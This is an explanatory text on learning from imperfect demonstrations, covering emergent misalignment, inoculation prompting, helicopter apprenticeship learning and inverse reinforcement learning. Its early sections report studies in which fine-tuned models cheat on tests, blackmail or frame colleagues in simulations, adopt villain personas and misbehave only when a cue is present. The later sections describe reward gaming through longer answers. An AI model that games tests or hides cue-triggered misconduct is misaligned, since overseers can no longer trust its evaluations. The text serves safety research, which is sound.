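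Betley and colleagues suggested that a request from a teacher explains the insecure code without the assistant being malicious. Suppose a malicious assistant would put a security hole in 90% of its answers to ordinary requests and an honest one in 1%, and that the odds of malice start at 1 to 10,000. By Bayes' rule, each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 90, so after three the odds are about 73 to 1 in favour of malice. When a teacher asks for insecure code, both kinds of assistant will usually supply it, so the examples leave the odds about the same.

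A model that copies a bug imitates the example and ignores the user's goal, while a model that praises Nazis after training on insecure code has generalized too broadly about the kind of character who would write such code. These failures seem like opposites, but both can come from predicting text by inferring who probably wrote it. Learning a reward for a language model from demonstrations carries a related risk, because that method also attributes motives to the demonstrator.

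The calculation leaves out an assistant that is merely incompetent, which would also write insecure code but would have no reason to be cruel. Evidence from inside the models suggests that fine-tuning brings out something more like a villain. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After fine-tuning on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

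The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. The most influential was one they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models largely corrected them. A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to give insecure code sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. That training supplied only a score for each answer, with no malicious text to copy, which suggests that the persona was already available in the model.

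The persona behind emergent misalignment probably comes from stories. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text related to them. They found recurring narratives about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides evidence that the persona exists before harmful fine-tuning, by extracting it from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned in this way. On this account, the model first learned to imitate villains from human writing, and a narrow set of bad examples then made that imitation its normal behaviour.

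In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of questions from other areas. It is less clear how often ordinary human mistakes would have this effect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that people had produced naturally, the models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or if the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on 200 harmless examples was also enough to remove the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code.

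### Inoculation prompting

A developer can deliberately give the model a reason for the bad behaviour, to try to keep it from drawing a broad conclusion. Two teams published this idea in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried the method on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns both habits. When every training prompt contained the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 answered later questions in English but still often used capitals. For the insecure code, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt almost eliminated emergent misalignment.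 The model still wrote insecure code, though, because the instruction accounted for the malice but not the coding habit.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the examples less surprising. An answer the instruction already made probable carries only a small penalty, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its general behavior. In support of this, an instruction of similar form that didn't mention the flaw in the code had no protective effect. Another of their results is harder to explain. Training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced some emergent misalignment, and the instruction about malice reduced it. Those answers aren't malicious, so if models do infer a character from examples, the inference can be very poor.

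Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the method also helps when a model copies too narrowly. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews on data where reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores and other reviews always had low ones. This is causal confusion, as in the brake light example, because the model can learn to rely on the mention of ambience. When the team added a statement to the training prompts that such reviews score higher, the trained model relied on the cue much less, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy.

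Another experiment applied the same method to programming answers written only to pass one visible test. A small model was trained entirely on these answers, with prompts that asked for cheating. Under two of the four prompt wordings, it solved more problems properly after training than before. In general, the instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training also gave the best protection against it. But none of the wordings made this model cheat before training, so surprise is probably not the full explanation.

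To use the method, a developer has to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance and describe it, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. When the aim was to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers in maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user on a version of this task designed to rule out shortcuts. That version requires the model to give the right answer as well as avoid agreeing with the wrong one.

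Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting may arise because the model learns to show the new behaviour only when a particular instruction is present. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that this can happen when every training example contains the same fixed instruction, even an arbitrary one. Removing the instruction then suppresses wanted and unwanted habits alike. Varying the wording brought back the wanted habits, but also some of the unwanted ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that, in models with 6.9 billion parameters, instructions describing the unwanted trait did better than placebo instructions. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in these models from about 7% to 0.3% or less.

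### Explaining the cheating before or during training

The early experiments used fixed examples, but in reinforcement learning a model produces its own attempts and can discover cheating for itself. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat almost every time. It also became more willing to blackmail people and frame a colleague in simulated workplaces. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic had earlier reported a similar result from its own training. However, a 2026 replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this kind of prompt.

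Jose and Stastny also tried giving the explanation before the model learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged in a debate. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37–0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25–0.36. Despite its stated opinion, the model still linked cheating with bad character, so a developer can't rely on what a model says about a behaviour to predict how it will generalise from learning it.

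### Bad behaviour that waits for a cue

Inoculation often ties the bad behaviour to a cue instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues showed this for several supposed cures. In their clearest example, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The model had generalised far too broadly, from poisoned recipes to bad advice about money, but it gave that advice only when the question contained something associated with fish.

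The table shows the same pattern with insecure code. The coding cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python text. The class cue was a statement that the user was preparing teaching materials.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% (coding) |
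| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% (coding) |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% (coding) |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% (class) |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | not reported here | 0.3% (class) |

The fourth row qualifies the original experiment's result. A legitimate request stopped GPT-4.1 from becoming misaligned in ordinary conversation, but some misalignment returned when a question resembled the training prompts. This return depends on the model, since GPT-4o hardly showed it.

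After inoculation, the inoculating instruction, or text that only resembles it, can trigger the unwanted behaviour. One dataset contained 90 harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When trained on it without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in the format of those facts. The researchers then trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most training runs, the model almost never called itself Hitler when they left the instruction out, but putting it back raised the rate to almost 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, often triggered the persona. A different inoculating instruction worked much better, and only close copies of it had this effect.

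A model that reacts to a prohibition as if it were a request is following the words and not their meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar effect with an invented word that marked unsafe training contexts, where negating the instruction often still produced misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the best predictor of whether a prompt would revive the behaviour was how closely the model's internal state matched its state during inoculated training, and that similarity of wording or meaning predicted it less well.

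Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem in some cases. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions from examples it had produced itself, only the exact inoculating instruction triggered misalignment, in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when the examples came from another model. Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation may be useful, because it often lowers the rate of bad behaviour even when a cue is present. But a standard safety test contains few such cues, so developers also need to test with prompts that resemble the flawed training examples, which they can do only for flaws they have already found.

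## Helicopter flight: inferring the goal behind imperfect demonstrations

Developers who use inoculation prompting have to describe a flaw before they can train against it. When a demonstrator's mistakes vary between attempts, a learner can sometimes separate them from what the demonstrator intended without anyone describing them. Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng showed this between 2008 and 2010 with radio-controlled helicopters that learned aerobatics from an expert pilot.

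Abbeel, Coates and colleagues had earlier reported the first autonomous flips and rolls on a real helicopter of this kind in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), but they had to write the target path by hand. That approach failed repeatedly on the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Nobody understood the aerodynamics well enough to write a path that the helicopter could physically fly.

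A recorded flight shows a path that a helicopter can fly, but not exactly the one the pilot meant to fly, because even an expert drifts sideways during a flip and flies loops that aren't quite round. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) treated each recording as a noisy version of one hidden trajectory, the intended flight. They estimated this trajectory from several recordings and had the helicopter fly it.

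### Estimating the intended flight

Averaging the recordings doesn't work, because the pilot never flies a manoeuvre at exactly the same pace twice. Two seconds into a flip, the helicopter might be upright in one recording and upside down in another. The average of the two is a helicopter standing on its tail. Neither flight was in that orientation at that moment, and it may be impossible to fly from the average position at the average speed.

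The team's model links the recordings to the hidden trajectory z with two equations:

> z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise
>
> y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise

The first equation requires the intended flight to be physically plausible. The function f is a rough model of how the helicopter moves, and b(t) corrects it at each point of the manoeuvre. In the second equation, y(j) is the j-th sample of a recording, and τ(j) is the moment of the intended flight it corresponds to. The term d(j) is the pilot's slow drift away from the right position, and the noise term represents smaller errors by the pilot and the sensors.

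The alignment τ accounts for differences in pace. The hidden trajectory has twice as many points as an average recording, so a pilot flying at the intended pace advances two points with each sample. The model also allows steps of one point when the pilot is slow and three when the pilot is fast.

If the team knew the alignment, estimating the trajectory would be a standard problem, and if they knew the trajectory, so would finding the alignment. Their algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

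1. With the alignment fixed, it estimates the trajectory by combining the recordings with the physical model, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the model predicts a height of 10 metres with a typical error of 2, and the recordings suggest 12 metres with a typical error of 1, the best estimate is 11.6 metres. The algorithm also re-estimates how large the typical errors are.
2. With the trajectory fixed, it finds the most probable alignment of each recording, using a technique that speech researchers developed to match words spoken at different speeds.

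This alternation has no guarantee of finding the best overall answer, but it worked well in practice.

Aligning the recordings also improved the physical model. The rough model came from 20 minutes of general flying and ignored the air that the rotor had already stirred up. In some manoeuvres, its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to three times the acceleration of gravity. After alignment, these errors appeared at the same points in every flight, so the algorithm could learn a correction for each point.

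The team used both recorded flights and spoken-style advice to infer the pilot's intention. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* that the pilot flew about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre, and the team kept the best five or so. They added advice of the kind a novice pilot would hear, such as to keep a flip in one place and a loop in a vertical plane. The algorithm treats this advice as another noisy observation, since no helicopter can flip perfectly on the spot. The algorithm also made the loops rounder and more consistent, although none of the advice mentioned roundness.

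The estimate improves on the individual flights because their errors partly cancel out. If each of five flights misses the intended height by about 2 metres, independently of the others, their average typically misses it by about 0.9 metres, which is 2/√5. But if the pilot always flies a metre too low at the same point, the average is also a metre too low there. Only advice or other information about the goal can correct an error that every flight shares.

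### How the helicopter compared with the pilot

The team flew the estimated trajectory using a reward function that penalises departures from it. Twenty times a second, the controller works out the best commands for the next two seconds from wherever the helicopter is, so it can recover from disturbances that no demonstration covered. During one tic-toc, a gust pushed the helicopter so far off course that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back.

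The tic-toc succeeded on the first attempt. The helicopter also flew two complete airshows of manoeuvres in rapid sequence. In the first airshow, its typical distance from the target path fell from 3.29 to 1.75 metres after the team refined the physical model with data from its own flights. During rolls on the spot, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the group's earlier controller.

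These figures don't compare the helicopter with the pilot. The distance from the target path shows how accurately the helicopter followed the estimate, not whether the estimate was what the pilot intended. The evidence that the helicopter outperformed the pilot is of two kinds. In plotted flight paths, the autonomous flights are usually more consistent, and the pilot agreed that the controller flew better than the demonstrations. In 2008 the team wrote that the controller had flown better in every case, and in 2010, more cautiously, that it flew as well as the pilot and often better.

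Some of the most impressive flights also relied on engineers who knew what a manoeuvre was for. The helicopter made 25 landings with its engine off, all without damage. For the last part of the descent, the engineers set the target by slowing down the pilot's best demonstration so that the helicopter would have no forward speed just above the ground. In "chaos", one of the hardest aerobatic manoeuvres, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. The pilot demonstrated only the flips, and the engineers added a spin of 320 degrees per second.

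The algorithm infers a path but not the reasons for it. This is enough for aerobatics, where flying the path is the whole task. Abbeel and Ng (2004) had already pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that following an expert's path would be useless in traffic, because the other cars are in different places each time. To drive in traffic, the learner needs to know which goals the expert was trading off against each other.

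### Matching what the expert achieves on average

Abbeel and Ng start from a list of features, measurable properties of a situation such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car. They assume the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w. The expected total reward of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is a list of how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later moments counting slightly less than earlier ones.

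This makes it possible to do as well as the expert without knowing the weights. Suppose an expert spends 60% of the time in the right-hand lane and 10% close behind another car, and a learner spends 58% and 11%. If the expert's weights are 0.7 for the lane and −0.3 for driving too close, the expert scores 0.390 per moment and the learner 0.373. Other weights would give other scores. But as long as their sizes add up to no more than 1, the gap can never exceed 0.02, the larger of the two differences in the averages. Abbeel and Ng write the general guarantee as

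> |w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the distance between the two lists of averages and the length of w is at most 1. A policy that matches the expert's averages to within ε therefore earns within ε of the expert's total, whatever the expert's weights are.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with a random one and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It repeats these steps until that margin is below ε. A designer can then pick one of the policies, or the algorithm can choose among them at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the averages as close as possible to the expert's.

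The algorithm may never find the expert's true weights, because several sets of weights can explain the same behaviour. The guarantee holds for all of them, but it assumes that the true reward depends only on the listed features, and it weakens in proportion to how much anything else affects that reward.

In a simulated world of 128 by 128 squares, this method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. The theoretical guarantee requires many more demonstrations than the method needed in practice. With 15 features, it takes about 19,000 to ensure with 95% confidence that the error is below a tenth of the largest possible total reward. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment also had 15 features, but used one demonstration of each driving style.

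### Learning from a driver who wants to crash

In that experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than every other car on the motorway, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers inspected the resulting policies and picked one.

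| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right-hand lane | 0% | 0% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive beside the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

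The learner reproduced all five styles. Its weights also distinguished a driver who was looking for collisions from one who didn't care about them. The fourth and fifth drivers spent the same share of time in collision, but the weight on collisions was about twelve times larger for the fourth. Abbeel and Ng's theory doesn't guarantee meaningful weights, but these mostly make sense.

The learner correctly inferred the goal of the driver who wanted to crash, and it spent slightly more time hitting cars than that driver did. A policy that had only copied the steering would have swerved at places where cars had been during the demonstration. Inferring the reward removes this over-literal copying, but here that makes the learner more dangerous because it can pursue the other cars wherever they are. The guarantee concerns only the demonstrator's reward, not anyone else's interests, so it would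 apply in the same way to drivers who roll through stop signs because they value the time saved.

### Choosing among the explanations

Feature matching doesn't settle which behaviour to choose, since many different mixtures of policies produce the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the probability distribution over whole trajectories that matches the demonstrated averages and otherwise spreads its probability as evenly as possible. Entropy is a measure of this evenness. The result is

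> P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials for all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each additional point of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

The maximum-entropy model also treats the demonstrator as noisily rational, but unlike the model in the corridor example, it doesn't apply the exponential to each choice separately. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves at the first junction, and the other two share a road before they split. Choosing junction by junction gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, only because of where the roads divide. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

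Learning the weights takes repeated small corrections. Each update changes the weights in proportion to

> average features in the demonstrations − average features the model expects.

For example, suppose two routes are identical except that one includes a sharp left turn, and drivers choose the one with the turn on one trip in ten. With a weight of 0 on sharp left turns, the model predicts 0.5 turns per trip, but the drivers made 0.1. The difference is −0.4, so the update lowers the weight to −0.4, where the model predicts 0.4 turns per trip, which is still too many. The updates continue until the weight is about −2.2, where the prediction matches the drivers' 0.1. As with the clerk's lapse in the corridor, a system that plans the best route with this weight always avoids the turn, which is an improvement only if the drivers' turns were slips.

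A city has too many routes to list one by one, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentials for all the routes onward from each junction. It then works forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of times each road is used. When chance affects the outcome of an action, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes this chance has little influence on how people behave.

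They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The map contained over 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features including road type, speed and turns. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted routes for the other 7,403. Its most probable route overlapped with the driver's for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 77% for the junction-by-junction model and 72% for always choosing the fastest route. The improvement over the fastest route is modest, presumably because taxi drivers mostly want to get there quickly.

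### Surpassing a poor teacher

Planning with an inferred reward can remove occasional slips, but it helps much less when every demonstration is poor. A standard IRL method looks for a reward under which the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, so if a beginner consistently plays a game badly, the inferred reward makes bad play look like the aim. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, added a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains why some attempts were better than others.

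A neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and its total over an attempt is r. For a worse attempt A and a better attempt B, the network's predicted probability of the correct order is

> exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Training raises this probability for pairs of short clips from the ranked attempts. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. If a simulated robot moved 10, 20 and 30 metres in three attempts, a reward for each metre travelled fits the ranking, and maximising it can take the robot much further than 30 metres. Ranking also rules out a reward that is always 0, which would make any demonstration optimal but can't account for one being better than another.

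Brown and colleagues tried the method on eight Atari games. For each game, the demonstrations were twelve attempts by a partly trained program, ranked by true score. The learner saw the screen with the score hidden and didn't know which buttons the demonstrator had pressed. The table compares the learner's true score with those of the best demonstration and a behaviour-cloning method that also learns without seeing the actions.

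| Game | Best demonstration | Behaviour cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four of them. Each method's score comes from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

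T-REX's largest gain, in Q*bert, is the weakest evidence that it inferred the goal. The learned reward agreed poorly with the true score for attempts better than the demonstrations. The policy scored so well because it repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained. But in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the learned reward kept rising with the true score well beyond the best demonstration, as it should when extrapolation succeeds.

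In Pong, the reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Among weak players, a longer game is usually better because the player is losing more slowly, so the ranking fits "keep the game going" as well as "win". These two goals would rank games differently only at a level of play that the demonstrations never reached. In Hero, a more complex game, the learner scored nothing, although its teacher scored more than 13,000. The learner also fell short of the best demonstration on one version of a task with a simulated four-legged robot. With novice human players as teachers, T-REX clearly beat the best demonstration in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

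*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows that causal confusion affects learned rewards as well as copied actions. In several simulated tasks, rewards learned from people's or programs' preferences predicted held-out preferences almost perfectly, but policies that maximised those rewards behaved poorly. Maximising a reward takes the policy into situations that were absent from the reward's training data, where the predicted reward can be high and the true reward low. Irrelevant features, errors in the preferences and hidden information all made this worse. Ranking the available demonstrations accurately is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise.

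T-REX doesn't need a perfect ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated up to about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. When paid online workers ranked videos of the Atari demonstrations, they put between 63% and 88% of the pairs in the right order, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For the simulated robots, ranking the attempts by when they happened during the demonstrator's training usually worked about as well as ranking them by score. A system can therefore infer a goal from a demonstrator who hasn't yet learned to achieve it, provided the demonstrator is improving.

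### Learning a reward from written answers

Language-model developers usually learn rewards from people's choices between pairs of answers. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that these comparisons can be noisy and expensive, and that collecting them may mean showing private material to annotators. Many developers already have demonstration answers for supervised fine-tuning. With inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they can infer a reward from those same answers and then train the model to maximise it.

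The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes IRL as making the demonstrated answers probable, as fine-tuning does, with the extra condition that the model must be the best policy for some reward. The review argues that a model trained this way can depart from the demonstrations while still following the intent inferred from them. It also repeats the argument that cloning errors grow with the square of the task's length, which is less persuasive since Foster and colleagues' result.

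*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning on tokens is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), so developers can extract a reward for each token from a fine-tuned model. The two approaches therefore differ less in how they fit demonstrations than their names suggest. The practical difference is that an explicit reward lets a developer judge and improve the model's own answers.

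Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested how much this adds. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, one is the answer's length, and the rest describe its topics. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers using these numbers. If D is the probability it gives that an answer is a demonstration, the reward is

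> log D.

The model generates answers to the same prompts and is trained to increase this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. As its answers improve, the classifier is retrained on the new ones. The aim, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, is to match the expert's features.

Most of the experiments used a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 4,000 demonstration answers, half written for adults and half for children. Another AI model compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

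| Model and demonstrations | Fine-tuning only | Inferred reward only | Fine-tuning, then inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4,000 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen, 500 | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B, 4,000 | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen, 4,000 from a different dataset | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

Adding the inferred reward after fine-tuning helped in every row, so the demonstrations contained something useful that copying them had not captured. Using the reward instead of fine-tuning was less dependable and did worse in the first row, which suggests that the two methods work best together when a developer has plenty of demonstrations.

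It is less clear that the gain comes from inferring what the demonstrators wanted. Two of the eight numbers already contain another model's judgement of quality. For Qwen, maximising the simple average of those two numbers after fine-tuning gave a win rate of only 73.8%, so the demonstrations did help determine how much each property should count. But for Gemma, maximising the same average gave 75.9%, well above PARED's 61.8%.

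The reward also caused a new problem when the researchers trained the classifier once and then left it unchanged. The fine-tuned Qwen model learned to write longer answers because they scored higher. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the model scored far better than the experts, with a randomly chosen demonstration beating one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time. But the model's win rate against the original model was 58.1%, much worse than with fine-tuning alone.

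Retraining the classifier during practice kept the answers at about 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% result. Removing length from the classifier's inputs was simpler and gave 83.7%, even without retraining during practice. The researchers could find this fix because the classifier had only a few named inputs and gave length a large positive weight. A reward computed by a large neural network would have been much harder to inspect.

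PARED takes more computation than fine-tuning. The model has to write new answers throughout training, a much larger model has to score them, and the classifier needs repeated updates. The demonstrations came from AI models, mainly GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles human mistakes. The results also depend on a single AI judge, which may give higher scores to answers of a certain style or length.

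*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model without a classifier, by making the features of its completions match those of the demonstrations. The features come from the internal activity of a second, unchanged language model. In programming and translation, this method produced more accurate results than supervised fine-tuning and did as well as reinforcement learning with an automatic check of each answer. It also predicted unseen demonstrations better than fine-tuning did, even though fine-tuning trains directly for that. The model again has to generate text during training, so Jelassi and colleagues developed a way to produce many completions in parallel to keep this practical.

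Learned rewards may be most useful where no automatic check exists. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic model learns to tell expert answers from the trained model's answers, while the trained model learns to reason its way to answers that the critic can't distinguish from the expert ones. On Countdown, a number puzzle, this method nearly matched training with a program that checks the solution. It also beat the other checker-free methods on mathematics and on writing poetry, where no program can decide whether an answer is right. The paper leaves to future work making training more stable across different tasks, reducing the number of examples needed and trying the method on the largest models. The critic's reward is also hard to interpret, so a developer might not notice if it favoured something irrelevant, such as length.

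## The cliff experiment: what an inferred reward can miss

A reward learner can identify everything a demonstrator cares about and still misjudge how much each thing matters. This mistake is most dangerous when one outcome is far worse than the rest. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, consider industrial robots that work close to people. Nobody can list or simulate every way such a robot might injure someone, so its developers might infer a reward from demonstrations. But a good demonstrator avoids both small nuisances and serious injuries, and the recordings may not show which outcomes are far worse.

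The experiment used a simulated grid of four squares by six, with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Each move carried a small penalty, reaching the goal earned a medium-sized reward, and falling ended the run with a very large penalty. As a baseline, the researchers gave 10,000 simulated runs to a maximum-entropy learner, which assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational. With unlimited data, this method would find the true reward. From 10,000 runs, it located both the cliff and the goal but massively underestimated the penalty for falling.

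In the other version, the demonstrator could choose how careful to be on each move. At care level c, a move went in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ and otherwise in a random direction. Each move carried a penalty that rose in proportion to c. The learner was given these penalties and the care level the demonstrator chose in each square. From 100 runs by a simulated demonstrator with 14 care levels, the learner recovered the severity of the fall.

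### Why care reveals the size of a penalty

A simplified calculation shows why care is so informative. Suppose someone walks along the edge, each level of care costs 1 point per step, and a quarter of failed moves go over the cliff. If the penalty for falling is L, raising care from c to c + 1 costs 1 point and saves, on average,

> L/4 × 2⁻⁽ᶜ⁺¹⁾.

The walker should keep adding care until the saving drops below 1. In the baseline, moves never fail, so a noisily rational walker falls only by choosing to step off. With β = 1, it does so with a probability of about e⁻ᴸ per step.

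| Penalty for falling | Chance of choosing to step off (baseline) | Best care level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10⁴³ | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 7 |

Ten thousand runs would contain few falls at a penalty of 10 and none at 100 or 1,000, so the baseline learner has almost no evidence about which penalty is right. The walker's care level, however, differs visibly between penalties, and a single step is enough to see it. A walker who chooses level 7 must think the penalty is between 512 and 1,024 points. The only exception is the highest available level, which gives a minimum for the penalty but no maximum.

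Hanslope and Aitchison also turned the grid into a game for a human player. The player takes more care by holding down an arrow key for longer, and the screen shows the penalty for each level of care. From ten runs, the learner again captured the severity of the fall, although the inferred rewards varied considerably. The player, one of the two researchers, understood the game and its best strategy. Most operators will know less about the dangers around a robot, and their care shows only how bad they believe an accident would be.

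It is hard to tell how much of the improvement over the baseline came from the care levels. The learners that were given them also used different algorithms from the baseline, and the researchers did not test those algorithms without the care levels. For the simulated demonstrations, they also set a maximum reward of 1,000. Nothing in the objective of the learner used there discouraged large rewards, so the cap may explain part of the penalty it found. Nobody enters a care level on a real robot, so Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using the speed of a person's actions instead, but people also slow down when they are tired or unsure what to do.

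### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The cliff is one case of a general problem, which is that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all of these functions for a given policy. One of them is the always-zero reward, which T-REX's rankings rule out. Other methods exclude it by also requiring, for example, that the demonstrated actions beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

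According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a subtler ambiguity remains because the behaviour of a noisily rational expert determines a reward only up to a "potential", an amount added when the expert enters a situation and subtracted when they leave it. Suppose a reward function adds 10 points for pressing the left button in a lift, which leads to the canteen, and subtracts 10 when the person leaves the canteen. The two amounts cancel, so the person's behaviour can't reveal whether the reward includes them. If an electrician then swaps the buttons, a robot that maximises this reward presses the left one, collects 10 points and arrives at the office, where nothing is subtracted when it leaves.

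Watching the person in more than one environment can help a system infer the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same features but different layouts. Teaching in the first grid recovered a reward that worked in both, but teaching only in the second left ambiguities that could cause failures in the first, even with unlimited feedback.

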